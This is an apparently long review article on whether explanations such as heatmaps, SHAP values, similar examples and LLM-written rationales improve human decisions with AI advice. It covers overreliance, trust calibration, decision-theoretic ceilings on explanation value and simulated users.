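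The ranking of explanation types seems to change with the task, as supporters of matching explanations to tasks would expect. But chance would also change the ranking if the types were about equally good, and with groups of this size it is hard to tell which is the cause. Larger experiments that repeat the same comparison on two tasks could show which, because a real reversal should recur with new participants.

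### Heatmaps in a factory and a radiology test

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest success in real work. Factory workers at Siemens looked at 200 images of electronic products and decided whether each product was defective. All of them saw a picture of a faultless product for comparison and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100. Half also saw a heatmap marking where the AI had found a possible defect. In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays, with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

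Balanced accuracy is the average of people's accuracy on defective products (or diseased lungs) and their accuracy on normal ones.

| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Factory workers: defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Radiologists: balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% | 82.2% |
| Radiologists: lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |

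Heatmaps reduced the factory workers' median error rate fivefold and their average error rate about threefold, from 11.4% to 3.7%. The workers took about five seconds per image with or without heatmaps. The radiologists found no more lesions with heatmaps, but they raised fewer false alarms. They correctly cleared about 77% of the X-rays without lesions when they had heatmaps and 68% when they had only the score (calculated from the table).

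The standardised gains were about 1.0 for the factory workers, roughly eleven times Haag's average, and 0.5 for the radiologists, roughly five times. Both groups were professionals doing tasks that closely resemble their jobs, whereas many of the weaker results come from online workers. So gains larger than nine decisions in 1,000 are possible.

Senoner and colleagues tested only heatmaps, so their experiments don't show that heatmaps are better than other explanations. A heatmap shows a worker where to look, and she can then compare that spot with the picture of the faultless product to see whether a component is missing. An arrow, or a note reading "check the upper left corner", might have worked just as well. With heatmaps, both groups scored slightly above the AI alone on average, but nobody worked without the AI, so we can't tell whether they achieved complementary performance.

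### When explanations added nothing

Alufaisan and colleagues got a very different result in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*. In two experiments, people predicted whether someone had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. Some saw an AI's predictions, and others also saw anchor rules. According to Haag's summary, the predictions improved accuracy but the rules added no significant benefit. People followed the AI more often when it was right, and the rules did not change that.

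Alufaisan and colleagues suspected that people had too much information to take in. Schemmer and colleagues report that in the experiment on reoffending, people who saw both predictions and rules did worse than people with no help. Haag counts both experiments as tests of counterfactuals, so they may have lowered the estimate for counterfactuals.

An explanation can also distort how people weigh the evidence. Haag describes an experiment by Bauer and colleagues in which people decided whether to invest in borrowers. An AI predicted repayment, and some participants also saw LIME explanations of how each borrower's characteristics affected the prediction. The explanations changed how much weight people gave those characteristics, and their decisions were sometimes worse than with the prediction alone. This task is more like bank lending than inspecting circuit boards is, but an investment game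 with online participants still differs from a loan officer's job.

The experiments differ in too many ways at once to show that explanations help experts with images and fail lay people with tables of data. The pattern also has exceptions, since explanations did not reliably improve the decisions of the fraud analysts, who were experts, and no heatmap helped with Colin and colleagues' fox photographs. The type of data is not a reliable predictor either. Schemmer and colleagues found larger gains on text than on tables, but they compared AI support with no support, so better predictions on text could account for the difference.

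The information people need to make a decision may be a better guide. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, the 2024 review of saliency maps, makes a similar point about people predicting an AI's output, and that point also fits the decisions here. A factory worker looking for a missing component needs a location, which a heatmap supplies. A location was not enough for the fox photographs, and SHAP values give a loan officer no new evidence about the applicant.

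## Does the type of explanation change when people follow or overrule the AI?

Two explanations can lead to almost the same joint accuracy through different mistakes, as A and B did in the example with 100 loan applications. Experiments that measure responses to correct and wrong advice separately have found such differences between types of explanation. Written rationales tend to make people follow the AI more often, including when it is wrong. The effects of heatmaps and examples of similar cases depend more on the individual explanation, which helps if it looks sound when the advice is correct and doubtful when the advice is wrong.

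### When people simply agree more often

If a decision has only two possible answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice is automatically right. The effect of an explanation on joint accuracy is then

change in accuracy = p × (rise in following correct advice) − (1 − p) × (rise in following wrong advice)

where p is the share of cases the AI gets right. Suppose an explanation makes the loan officer follow the model ten percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. Her accuracy rises by eight points if the model is right 90% of the time, by four points if it is right 70% of the time, and not at all if it is right half the time. In none of these cases has she become better at telling good advice from bad.

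In an earlier experiment, Lai and Tan reported that explanations improved both trust and decisions. They measured trust by people's willingness to accept the AI's predictions, and Zhang and colleagues noticed that this willingness tended to rise whether the predictions were correct or incorrect. Accuracy can also stay the same while behaviour changes, because people may agree with the AI more often both when it is right and when it is wrong, and the two effects can cancel out.

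### What users know about the task

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared four types of explanation on two tasks. In one, 782 people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the other, 561 people predicted whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. Wang and Yin expected people to know more about reoffending than about forests, and 83% of participants in a pilot study said they did.

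Participants saw either no explanation or one of four types: feature importance (a global explanation), feature contribution (a feature attribution), similar past cases or counterfactuals. Each person judged 32 cases, making one prediction before seeing the model's prediction and a final one afterwards. Wang and Yin measured overtrust and undertrust from these decisions.

The effects of the explanations differed greatly between the two tasks. An extended 2022 version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, added a third experiment and tested whether each type of explanation improved people's understanding of the model, helped them recognise when it was uncertain, and supported calibrated trust. Many of the explanations met none of these criteria on the unfamiliar task, but feature contribution met more of them on the familiar task, even when the model was complex.

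This is plausible. Someone with views about crime can object if a model weighs a defendant's age heavily, while someone who knows nothing about forests has no reason to object to the weight it gives soil type. But the two tasks differ in other ways, and participants rated their own knowledge. A person may feel knowledgeable about reoffending because of a stereotype, and an explanation that matches the stereotype could make her trust a bad prediction. The overall verdict also combines three criteria, and an explanation can improve understanding without making people better at rejecting wrong advice.

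*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports less favourable results for feature-based explanations, which did not improve people's decisions and increased overreliance. Example-based explanations led to better decisions than feature-based ones and helped people achieve complementary performance.

The paper traces this difference to three kinds of intuition people used to reason about the AI's predictions. A loan officer might have a hunch that the applicant will repay, a view about how much debts ought to matter, and a sense of which applicants the model tends to get wrong. She can overrule the model only if one of these gives her a reason. To use a list of contributions, she has to judge the model's weights, which may be hard even for an expert. If she sees a similar borrower who repaid, she can compare that person directly with the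 applicant.

The two sets of results differ on which type is best, but both suggest that an explanation helps people overrule the AI only if they have relevant knowledge to check it against. A bank should therefore be wary of experiments in which online workers decide on loans. Its loan officers know more about lending, so they might benefit from a feature attribution that had no effect on lay people.

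### Mushrooms and the same method with different effects

JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes three experiments by computer scientists and psychologists at Johannes Kepler University Linz. Participants imagined gathering mushrooms for a stew with an app. For each photograph, the app listed the most likely species, their probabilities and whether they were edible, and the participant decided whether to pick the mushroom. The risk is clear because the death cap, about 30 grams of which can kill, resembles the edible parasol mushroom.

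The first experiment had 410 participants. Those who saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and similar images made more correct decisions than those who saw only the predictions, while a short lesson on how the AI worked had no significant effect. A later experiment repeated the comparison at an arts festival, where visitors searched an artificial forest for model mushrooms. Among the 328 visitors who provided usable data, explanations again improved decisions, but some of the earlier results on self-reported trust did not recur.

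Neither experiment could show which of the two explanations had helped, although visitors said they had mostly looked at the similar images. The third experiment, published as *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (2024), therefore tested three methods separately on 501 people. One group saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, another saw similar images, a third saw a map linking the highlighted regions to concepts associated with mushrooms, and a fourth saw no explanation.

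Similar images improved decisions the most overall, but the effects varied by mushroom. Before the experiment, the team had sorted the explanations into reassuring ones, which seemed to make sense, and concerning ones, in which something looked wrong. For example, a heatmap that highlights only the background is concerning because the AI seems to have ignored the mushroom. The team expected reassuring explanations to help when the AI was right and concerning ones to help when it was wrong. Similar images and the concept maps did work particularly well in those cases.

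The same method can therefore protect one person and endanger another. Suppose the app mistakes a death cap for an edible parasol. If the parasols in the similar images look just like the mushroom in the photograph, the user has one more reason to pick it. If they look nothing like it, she has a reason to leave it alone.

The evidence on exposing the AI's errors is weaker than the number of participants suggests. Only two mushrooms had both a wrong prediction and similar images that looked concerning, so the large benefit for those two might not extend to other mistakes. The researchers also judged for themselves which explanations were concerning.

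### Correct explanations of wrong advice

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested the same idea with independent ratings of the explanations. The researchers recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learnt to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant answered "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". The researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were correct.

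Everyone judged 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: the AI's suggestion alone, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with a written rationale, or with both. The rationales came from a model trained on sentences from real radiology reports. Participants thought each condition used a different AI, but the same classifier made all the suggestions.

Three experienced radiologists had rated the correctness of each explanation, meaning the accuracy of its medical information, on a seven-point scale. A correct explanation may not be faithful, because it can describe an X-ray accurately without describing how the model reached its prediction. Correctness also differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems.

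An explanation of wrong advice can still be largely correct. If the AI wrongly suggests pneumonia, the heatmap may highlight a real shadow on the lung that could indicate pneumonia but has another cause. For wrong suggestions, the radiologists therefore rated how well the explanation pointed to signs that would matter for the suggested finding. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median rating, which gives four combinations of right or wrong advice with a higher- or lower-rated explanation.

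| AI's advice | Correctness of explanation | Name | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | High | Convincing | The clinician accepts the correct advice |
| Correct | Low | Confusing | The clinician doubts the correct advice and may reject it |
| Wrong | High | Misleading | The clinician accepts the wrong advice |
| Wrong | Low | Revealing | The clinician notices a problem and rejects the wrong advice |

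Explanations should help when the advice and the explanation are both right (the convincing case) or both wrong (the revealing case), and do harm when only one of them is right. A more accurate explanation is therefore not always better for the decision, because accurate details make wrong advice more believable.

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, clinicians were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with a written rationale alone than with both a rationale and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone. In the misleading cases, they were about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI with a rationale than with no explanation.

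Rationales had the opposite effect in the confusing cases, where the advice was correct but the explanation was poor. Clinicians were 6.6 points more accurate with a rationale than with a heatmap and 5.7 points more accurate than with the two combined. They appear to have followed the advice more readily when text, even poor text, accompanied it. Overall, they agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with a rationale, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other explanation types.

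The effect of heatmaps depended more on their content. They lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when their correctness did not match that of the advice. Kayser and colleagues found no such drop for rationales, but rationales still led people to agree more with wrong advice. The combined result hides this because the misleading and confusing cases had opposite effects on accuracy.

When the explanations' correctness matched that of the advice, clinicians were most accurate if they saw both types. Accuracy in those cases was 76.5% with rationales alone, and the paper's reported differences imply about 77% with no explanation, 79% with heatmaps and 84% with both. Kayser and colleagues suggest that clinicians combined the text and the image to work out whether the AI was right. Only someone who saw both could notice, for example, that a rationale mentioned fluid at the base of the left lung while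 the heatmap highlighted the right lung.

These figures are estimates from a statistical model. Several of the differences were no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the advantage of showing both explanations in the matching cases remained. The researchers also chose X-rays to cover the full range of explanation quality, so the four combinations would occur in different proportions in a hospital. An explanation method that helped on average in this sample could do harm in another, or the reverse.

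### Why the mix of combinations matters

Whether an explanation helps the loan officer depends on how often it looks sound when the model is right and how often it looks sound when the model is wrong. Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 applications, and she follows it when the explanation looks sound and overrules it otherwise.

| | Explanation type C | Explanation type D |
|---|---|---|
| Looks sound when the model is right | 70 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
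| Looks sound when the model is wrong | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Model's accuracy when the explanation looks sound | 82% | 93% |
| Model's accuracy when it looks doubtful | 67% | 40% |
| Officer's accuracy | 75% | 85% |

With type C, she would do better to ignore the explanations and accept every prediction, since the model is right 80% of the time. With type D, she beats the model by five percentage points, because a doubtful explanation usually means a wrong prediction. A user study that included only correct predictions would not distinguish between the two types.

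Loan explanations may often resemble type C. A feature attribution lists real debts and missed payments even when the model wrongly predicts default, so most of the model's mistakes would fall into the misleading category.

In Kayser and colleagues' study, radiologists generally gave lower ratings to explanations of wrong advice, so the explanations carried some information about the AI's errors. The clinicians made better use of that information with images than with text alone. When they correctly disagreed with the AI, they rated less correct heatmaps as more useful, apparently because a poor heatmap had helped them spot the mistake. They did not rate poor rationales this way.

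### Does persuasive wording increase overreliance?

Text explanations might raise agreement with the AI because they sound confident. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying the wording of rationales written by a large language model. The 320 participants, recruited online, predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone in a census earned more than a given amount. GPT-4o supplied the AI predictions, which were right about 70% of the time.

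One group saw only the prediction. The others also saw a rationale in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The rationales had similar lengths and reading levels, but the extreme ones contained some exaggerated and manipulative language. The rationales appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to discourage people from skipping them. Each person made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

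Contrary to their predictions, Marusich and colleagues found that more persuasive wording did not make people follow the AI more or decide less accurately. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the four groups (p = 0.44). People followed the AI reliably more often with neutral rationales than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The increase with mildly persuasive rationales was not statistically significant, and extremely persuasive ones produced no further increase, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

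An exploratory analysis separated correct from wrong predictions. People in every group followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, so they could partly tell them apart. People in the prediction-only group appeared to do this best. Much of the additional agreement in the groups with rationales was with wrong predictions, where agreement rose as much as it did for correct ones, and sometimes more.

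Under the formula given earlier, more agreement can leave accuracy unchanged. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, the gains and losses in accuracy cancel if agreement with wrong predictions rises about 2.3 times as much as agreement with correct ones. If both rose by five percentage points, accuracy would rise by two points. The experiment could easily have missed a change that small. Each style had 80 readers, and if individual scores had a standard deviation of about ten points, the margin of error when comparing two groups would be about three points either way.

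So the experiment gives stronger evidence that rationales increased agreement than that they left accuracy exactly the same. The finding that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions is also tentative, because Marusich and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance.

Persuasive rationales may have had other drawbacks. People took longest to decide after reading the extremely persuasive ones, even though the timer started only once the full text had appeared. About 23% and 24% of people in the two persuasive groups were more accurate than the AI, compared with 30% in the prediction-only group and 31% in the neutral group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

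Marusich and colleagues ran their GPT-4o prompts on newer models and compared the predictions and text. They did not expect people to respond very differently to the newer models, but they haven't tested that with participants. The rationales in their study also argued for whatever the model had predicted. They cite an experiment by Danry and colleagues (2025) in which deliberately deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

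### Why more trust is not better calibration

Designers often measure trust with a questionnaire, but a high score doesn't mean that an explanation helps people when the AI is wrong. In Kayser and colleagues' survey, participants gave written rationales an average rank of 1.85 out of 4, where 1 is best, compared with 2.05 for rationales and heatmaps together, 2.98 for no explanation and 3.11 for heatmaps alone. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with rationales, although the two were equally accurate. Yet when the AI was wrong, clinicians did worst with rationales.

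The link between trust and performance can even be negative. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, gave 136 people an AI's answers to questions about short texts, with explanations produced by humans or machines. People who reported more trust in the AI, or more satisfaction with its explanations, generally performed worse. Those who saw one kind of machine-made heatmap gave the lowest ratings for trust, helpfulness and quality but scored highest on the task. Performance did not differ significantly between explanation types, so this doesn't show that bad explanations improve decisions.

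The AI in that experiment was wrong half the time, so distrusting it was useful. To see how much the error rate matters, suppose a loan officer follows 95% of correct predictions and 40% of wrong ones. A new explanation raises her trust, so she follows all correct predictions and 60% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, her accuracy falls by 7.5 percentage points. If it is right 95% of the time, her accuracy rises by almost 4 points.

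She behaves the same way in both banks and has become worse at distinguishing correct from wrong predictions. The gap between her two rates has shrunk from 55 points to 40. Researchers can therefore find a positive correlation between explanations and trust, or between trust and accuracy, even when calibration has worsened. Pooling more such studies would make the estimate of the correlation more precise but wouldn't solve this problem. To detect better calibration, researchers have to check whether trust rises for correct advice, falls for wrong advice, or both.

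In *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023) gave clinical scenarios with four classes of explanation to 41 medical practitioners who often used clinical decision-support software. The practitioners made decisions, rated the explanations and then gave interviews. They thought some classes contributed more to trust calibration than others, and that this also depended on whether the design suited the constraints of their job.

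These views are useful for designing an interface, since a busy doctor may never open an explanation that takes too long to read. But they are opinions about what would help with calibration, and such opinions can be wrong. The clinicians in Kayser and colleagues' experiment, who also had medical training, favoured the rationales that made them more likely to accept wrong advice.

One part of a design can also affect questionnaire answers while another affects decisions. In *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 280 people screen X-rays of baggage with an AI that made a series of correct decisions and then several errors in a row. Participants saw either heatmaps or similar images as explanations, which the system gave for every bag, only for difficult bags, or only on request.

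The type of explanation affected how often people followed the AI while it was making errors, while the way the system offered explanations affected how much people said they trusted it. A designer who relied on the trust questionnaire could have changed when explanations appeared and missed the effect of their type on behaviour. People also behaved differently after the AI had missed a threat than after it had raised a false alarm, so a trial with only one kind of error may not predict how people will respond to the other.

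### Method, content and wording

An experiment that compares two explanation methods can find an effect that has little to do with the methods themselves. For example, people may respond differently because one set of explanations contains more errors or argues for only one answer.

Written rationales themselves seem to make people agree with the AI more often. Agreement rose with both a small medical model and GPT-4o, and among both clinicians and online workers. Screeners in Lane and colleagues' field experiment also followed recommendations more often when they came with rationales. Greater accuracy can't explain why the clinicians agreed more often, because the radiologists generally rated the rationales as less correct than the heatmaps.

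Text explanations don't always increase overreliance, but they seem to when they argue only for the AI's answer. The rationales that helped students overrule wrong answers to law-school questions in Cohen and colleagues' experiment discussed every option, whereas those in Marusich and colleagues' experiment defended a single prediction. Pafla and colleagues also cite work by Morrison and colleagues in which causal explanations written by people reduced overreliance.

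For heatmaps and similar images, most of the evidence suggests that when people follow or overrule the AI depends more on what the explanation shows than on its type. The same methods helped or harmed depending on whether they gave people a reason to doubt the advice when it was wrong. Similar images had the best average result for mushrooms, but their lead could have shrunk or reversed if the researchers had chosen a larger share of mushrooms for which the AI was wrong and the images were reassuring. Wang and Yin's results suggest that the user's knowledge also matters, because people can't recognise a doubtful explanation without knowing what a sound one would look like.

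More convincing wording has not necessarily made people agree with the AI more often. Marusich and colleagues found no further increase in agreement when they made neutral rationales more persuasive. They also cite Martens and colleagues (2025), who used a language model to turn SHAP values into stories. General users found the stories more convincing in 93% of cases and understood the model's reasoning better, but they were no more or less likely to agree with its decisions.

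If a bank's officers accept too many wrong predictions, the bank would do better to test a change in the content of the language model's rationales, such as arguing for both possible outcomes, than to ask for a more neutral tone. A more neutral tone is unlikely to solve the problem because neutral rationales were the ones that reliably raised agreement.

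## Can a designer tell in advance whether an explanation could help?

A trial with loan officers can show whether an explanation improves their decisions, but telling similar methods apart takes thousands of reviewed applications. The bank would avoid much of that work if it could first rule out methods with no real chance of helping. It could calculate the most that any explanation could improve decisions on the task, or train a computer model to do the officer's task and compare how well the model does with each explanation.

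Such a calculation would also make a trial easier to interpret. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman points out that researchers may not know why an explanation had unimpressive results. The method may have failed, the task may have been too easy or too hard, or users may have had a different idea of what counted as a good answer.

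### The best score anyone could reach

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) values an explanation by how much it could improve a particular decision. The designer first specifies the possible actions and states of the world, the utility of each action in each state, and the prior, which is how likely each state is before anyone looks at the case.

Their example is a doctor deciding whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not ordering one scores a fixed amount in between, because nobody learns whether the patient had the disease. If that amount is 0.5, a biopsy is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 50%.

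Suppose 100 patients have a chest scan and 45 of them have the disease.

| Scan | Patients | With the disease | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow with a ragged edge | 40 | 36 | Biopsy |
| Shadow with a smooth edge | 30 | 6 | No biopsy |
| No shadow | 30 | 3 | No biopsy |

A doctor who knew only the prior would do best to order no biopsies, for an average score of 0.50. An ideal decision-maker reads every scan perfectly and knows how often each finding goes with the disease. She orders a biopsy only for the 40 patients with ragged shadows:

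best score with the scans = (36 × 1 + 4 × 0 + 60 × 0.5) ÷ 100 = 0.66

The scans are therefore worth 0.16. A doctor who has no other information about the patients can't expect to average more than 0.66, however good the explanations are.

### Why an ideal decision-maker needs no explanation

If the ideal decision-maker also gets an AI's prediction and a heatmap, her best score is still 0.66. A program computed the heatmap from the scan and the prediction, so it adds no information to what she already has. Guo and colleagues prove this for any explanation that depends only on the inputs and the prediction. The proof uses a theorem by Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal can't make it more informative. If she has all the model's inputs, the prediction is redundant too.

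Anyone who expects SHAP values to help a loan officer is assuming that she misses something in the application. That is reasonable if she is busy and has dozens of figures to read. The SHAP values might make a pattern easier to find, or help her judge whether the prediction is right.

Both kinds of help depend on what the decision-maker already knows, as Wang and Yin's forest experiment suggested. Without that knowledge, she could still use a statement that the prediction has a 70% chance of being right.

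The proof does not cover explanations that bring in outside information. A link to a payslip that the officer hasn't seen could help even an ideal decision-maker, and so could an explanation that reveals an input only the model had.

Guo and colleagues also disagree with Fok and Weld, who argued that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the AI's answer. An explanation might look odd more often when the prediction is wrong, and the loan officer could learn to use that correlation even though she can't check whether the applicant will repay.

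### Three values

Guo and colleagues define three quantities for a designer to estimate in turn.

theoretical value = best score with the features − best score with only the prior

human-complementary value = best score with the features − best score with only the person's own decisions

behavioural value = people's average score with the explanation − their average score without it

In the biopsy example, the theoretical value is 0.66 − 0.50 = 0.16. It is the same for every explanation method because it describes the task. When a task's theoretical value is close to zero, treating everyone alike works almost as well as studying each case, so the designer has little reason to test explanations.

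Suppose the doctor sees the scan and the AI's prediction but overlooks the shadows' edges. She orders a biopsy for all 70 patients with a shadow, 42 of whom have the disease, and scores (42 + 30 × 0.5) ÷ 100 = 0.57. An ideal decision-maker who knew only which patients she had chosen for biopsy could not score higher. The human-complementary value is therefore 0.66 − 0.57 = 0.09, which is what the scans could still add to her judgement.

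Measuring the behavioural value requires an experiment. Suppose a heatmap draws her attention to the edges, and she now skips the biopsy for 20 of the 30 patients with smooth shadows. Four of those 20 are ill. Her score rises to (38 + 50 × 0.5) ÷ 100 = 0.63, so the behavioural value is 0.06, two thirds of the possible improvement. Without the ceiling, a designer would know only that the score had risen by 0.06.

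A small human-complementary value doesn't quite rule out a benefit, because the value is based on what an ideal decision-maker could do with the doctor's decisions, which can be more than the doctor achieves herself. If she orders far too many biopsies, she may score below 0.50, and anything that makes her order fewer will help. The gap between her actual score and the ceiling is a safer limit on the possible benefit.

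Guo and colleagues compare methods by calculating how well an ideal decision-maker would do with only the explanation. A heatmap that marked each shadow but not its edge would allow a score of 0.57, a gain of 0.07. The remaining gain of 0.09 would have to come from the scan.

### A medical demonstration

Guo and colleagues applied the method to hospital records and chest X-rays, again with a score of 0.5 for no biopsy. The disease was cardiac dysfunction, which they inferred from two blood tests. The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly 25% of the baseline, so an ideal decision-maker could raise the average score from about 0.50 to about 0.62.

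They compared LIME, SHAP and two kinds of example: the most similar patient with the same prediction and the most similar patient with a different one. On its own, each kind of example carried more information about the disease than LIME or SHAP. All four carried far less than the full 0.12, so even with the best one, a doctor would have to get most of the information from the X-ray.

Guo and colleagues warn that the ranking may not match how effective the explanations are in practice, so it may not be a good reason to choose examples. An explanation that carries little information itself can still direct a doctor to the right part of the X-ray.

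The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which would mean that the decisions treated as the doctors' contained almost none of the available information. The researchers derived those decisions by applying a rule to radiologists' reports. No doctor made them, so the figure is weak evidence of what a doctor would miss.

### Two old experiments

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments with real participants. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Both types of explanation reliably improved accuracy, heatmaps by about 10 percentage points and similar reviews by about 8. But heatmaps that highlighted random words also improved it by 7 points, and the intervals for all three overlap. Much of the gain may therefore not have come from the content of the explanations.

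People's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, leaving plenty of room for improvement. But the theoretical value was too high a ceiling to rule anything out. The reported figures imply that it was about 0.5 on a task with two possible answers, which means an ideal reader would be right almost every time.

The other experiment was Bansal and colleagues' study of beer and book reviews, in which explanations changed accuracy by two points at most. Almost none of the explanations contained information that people's own decisions lacked. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the disappointing result.

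This claim goes too far, because the prediction was made after the experiment and doesn't follow from the paper's theory. In the medical demonstration, the explanations by themselves also added little to the human decisions, yet the paper describes that task as one where explanations had potential. If explanations help mainly by helping people use the features, one that contains little information by itself could still help.

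Estimating the ceiling is difficult too. Every X-ray or review is different, so a program that treats each one as unique will seem to predict its outcome perfectly. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases, but grouping discards detail, so participants who see the original images may beat the estimated ceiling. Participants may also know things that aren't in the data, such as what an officer learned from meeting the applicant. The designer can check for this by adding people's decisions to the features and seeing whether the best score rises.

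For the bank, the calculation is most useful when the ceiling is low. Suppose officers who see the model's prediction are right on 79% of old applications, and the estimated ceiling is 81%. An explanation could add about two percentage points at most, and the bank might decide a trial isn't worth the cost. If the ceiling were 95%, the bank would know that better decisions were possible but not which explanation would produce them.

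### Predicting the better AI before an experiment

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the approach more strictly in a preregistered experiment, reported in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. They had 421 people guess house prices from six features, then revise their guesses after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers disguised two of the features, the year of remodelling and a quality rating, so that people could make little use of them.

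One AI used all six features and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's data so that the two were about equally accurate. They calculated that the first should add more to people's own guesses, because it also used the two features that people couldn't understand.

Participants saw the AI's prediction alone, with SHAP values, or with SHAP values and highlighting. The researchers had collected guesses from other people beforehand, and the highlighting marked the features through which the AI added the most information to those guesses.

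With the first AI, the average error fell by 6.9 percentage points with highlighting, 5.9 with plain SHAP and 6.0 with no explanation. Plain SHAP therefore gave no advantage over the prediction alone, while highlighting, which was built around what people lacked, gave an advantage of about one point. This is unusually good evidence for choosing an explanation's content by calculation.

The evidence that the calculation picked the better AI is weaker. Averaged over the three displays, errors fell by 6.2 points with the first AI and 6.0 with the second. With highlighting, the second AI reduced errors by only 5.3 points. If the groups were about the same size, the second AI's average for the other two displays was about 6.3, compared with 5.9 for the first. The AI with more to add was apparently better only when the display showed people where its extra information was.

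The researchers also built the missing information into the task, as they acknowledge. A bank would first have to find out what its officers overlook, for example by having them decide some old applications without explanations.

### Training a model to stand in for the user

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* describes a more direct approach, which is to simulate users. The researcher first assembles cases, each of which pairs exactly what a participant would see, such as an application with its prediction and SHAP values, with the correct answer to the participant's question. She then trains a separate model for each explanation method to predict that answer and tests the models on new cases. If the model trained with LIME is much more accurate than the one trained with SHAP, LIME contains more usable information for that question.

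The paper compared simulated users with 20 people per condition on two tasks. In the first, they judged whether making a piece of furniture longer would raise its predicted price. In the second, they judged whether a model's training data contained an error that replaced some high earners' true ages with the average age. One of the explanations came from a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each feature.

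| Task | Explanation | Simulated users' accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Furniture | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Furniture | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| Furniture | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Data error | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| Data error | GAM | 100% | 64.4% |
| Data error | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Data error | Prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The simulation correctly identified which methods helped people on each task. LIME was clearly the best method on the furniture task but far behind SHAP on the data-error task. The furniture question is about the effect of changing one feature, which LIME estimates and SHAP does not.

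Only the large differences found with simulated users also appeared with people. On the furniture task, simulated users did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. According to the paper, small differences may not generalise, and the simulated accuracy is not a forecast of human accuracy.

Simulated users also can't reveal problems with how people read an explanation, because they are models trained on the numbers, without the instructions, the layout or the timer. In pilot studies for the furniture task, the researchers gave people a fuller definition of the importance scores. Several participants misread it as telling them how to answer, so the researchers shortened it.

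In both tasks people answered questions about a model, and nobody had to decide whether to follow its advice. The fraud analysts' work is closer to the bank's problem.

### Simulated fraud analysts

In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) simulated Amarasinghe and colleagues' trial at the online retailer. For each condition, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 1,000 transactions. It received the same 112 features, fraud score and explanation as the analysts. They then tested it on the 500 transactions that the analysts had reviewed in that condition.

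The table gives percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions, so lower is better. The last column comes from a second simulation without the transaction data.

| Explanation | Fraud model alone | Real analysts | Simulated analyst | Simulated analyst, transaction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (score only) | 13.3% | 9.2% | 9.7% | not tested |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 10.0% | 7.1% | 7.2% |
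| TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 9.7% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| LIME | 16.4% | 11.6% | 10.3% | 15.2% |

When the simulated analyst saw everything, no explanation was reliably better than the score alone, and the three methods did not reliably differ from one another. The trial with real analysts had found the same. Martin and colleagues conclude that the simulation could have helped the retailer choose better candidates before the trial.

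The agreement is weak evidence. The 90% interval for the simulated analyst with only the score runs from 4.7% to 12.7%, so almost any modest difference would have counted as unreliable. The ideal-decision-maker result is another reason for caution. The simulated analyst already had the whole transaction and the score, so an explanation computed from them could help it only by making patterns easier to learn. The simulation could therefore have found no benefit even if the explanations had helped real people a great deal.

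The simulated analyst had lower regret with TreeInterpreter and TreeSHAP than with the score alone, while real analysts had the lowest regret with the score alone. Both had the highest regret with LIME, but the transactions in that condition seem to have been harder, since the fraud model alone lost 16.4% on them. The simulated analyst improved on that model most in the LIME condition.

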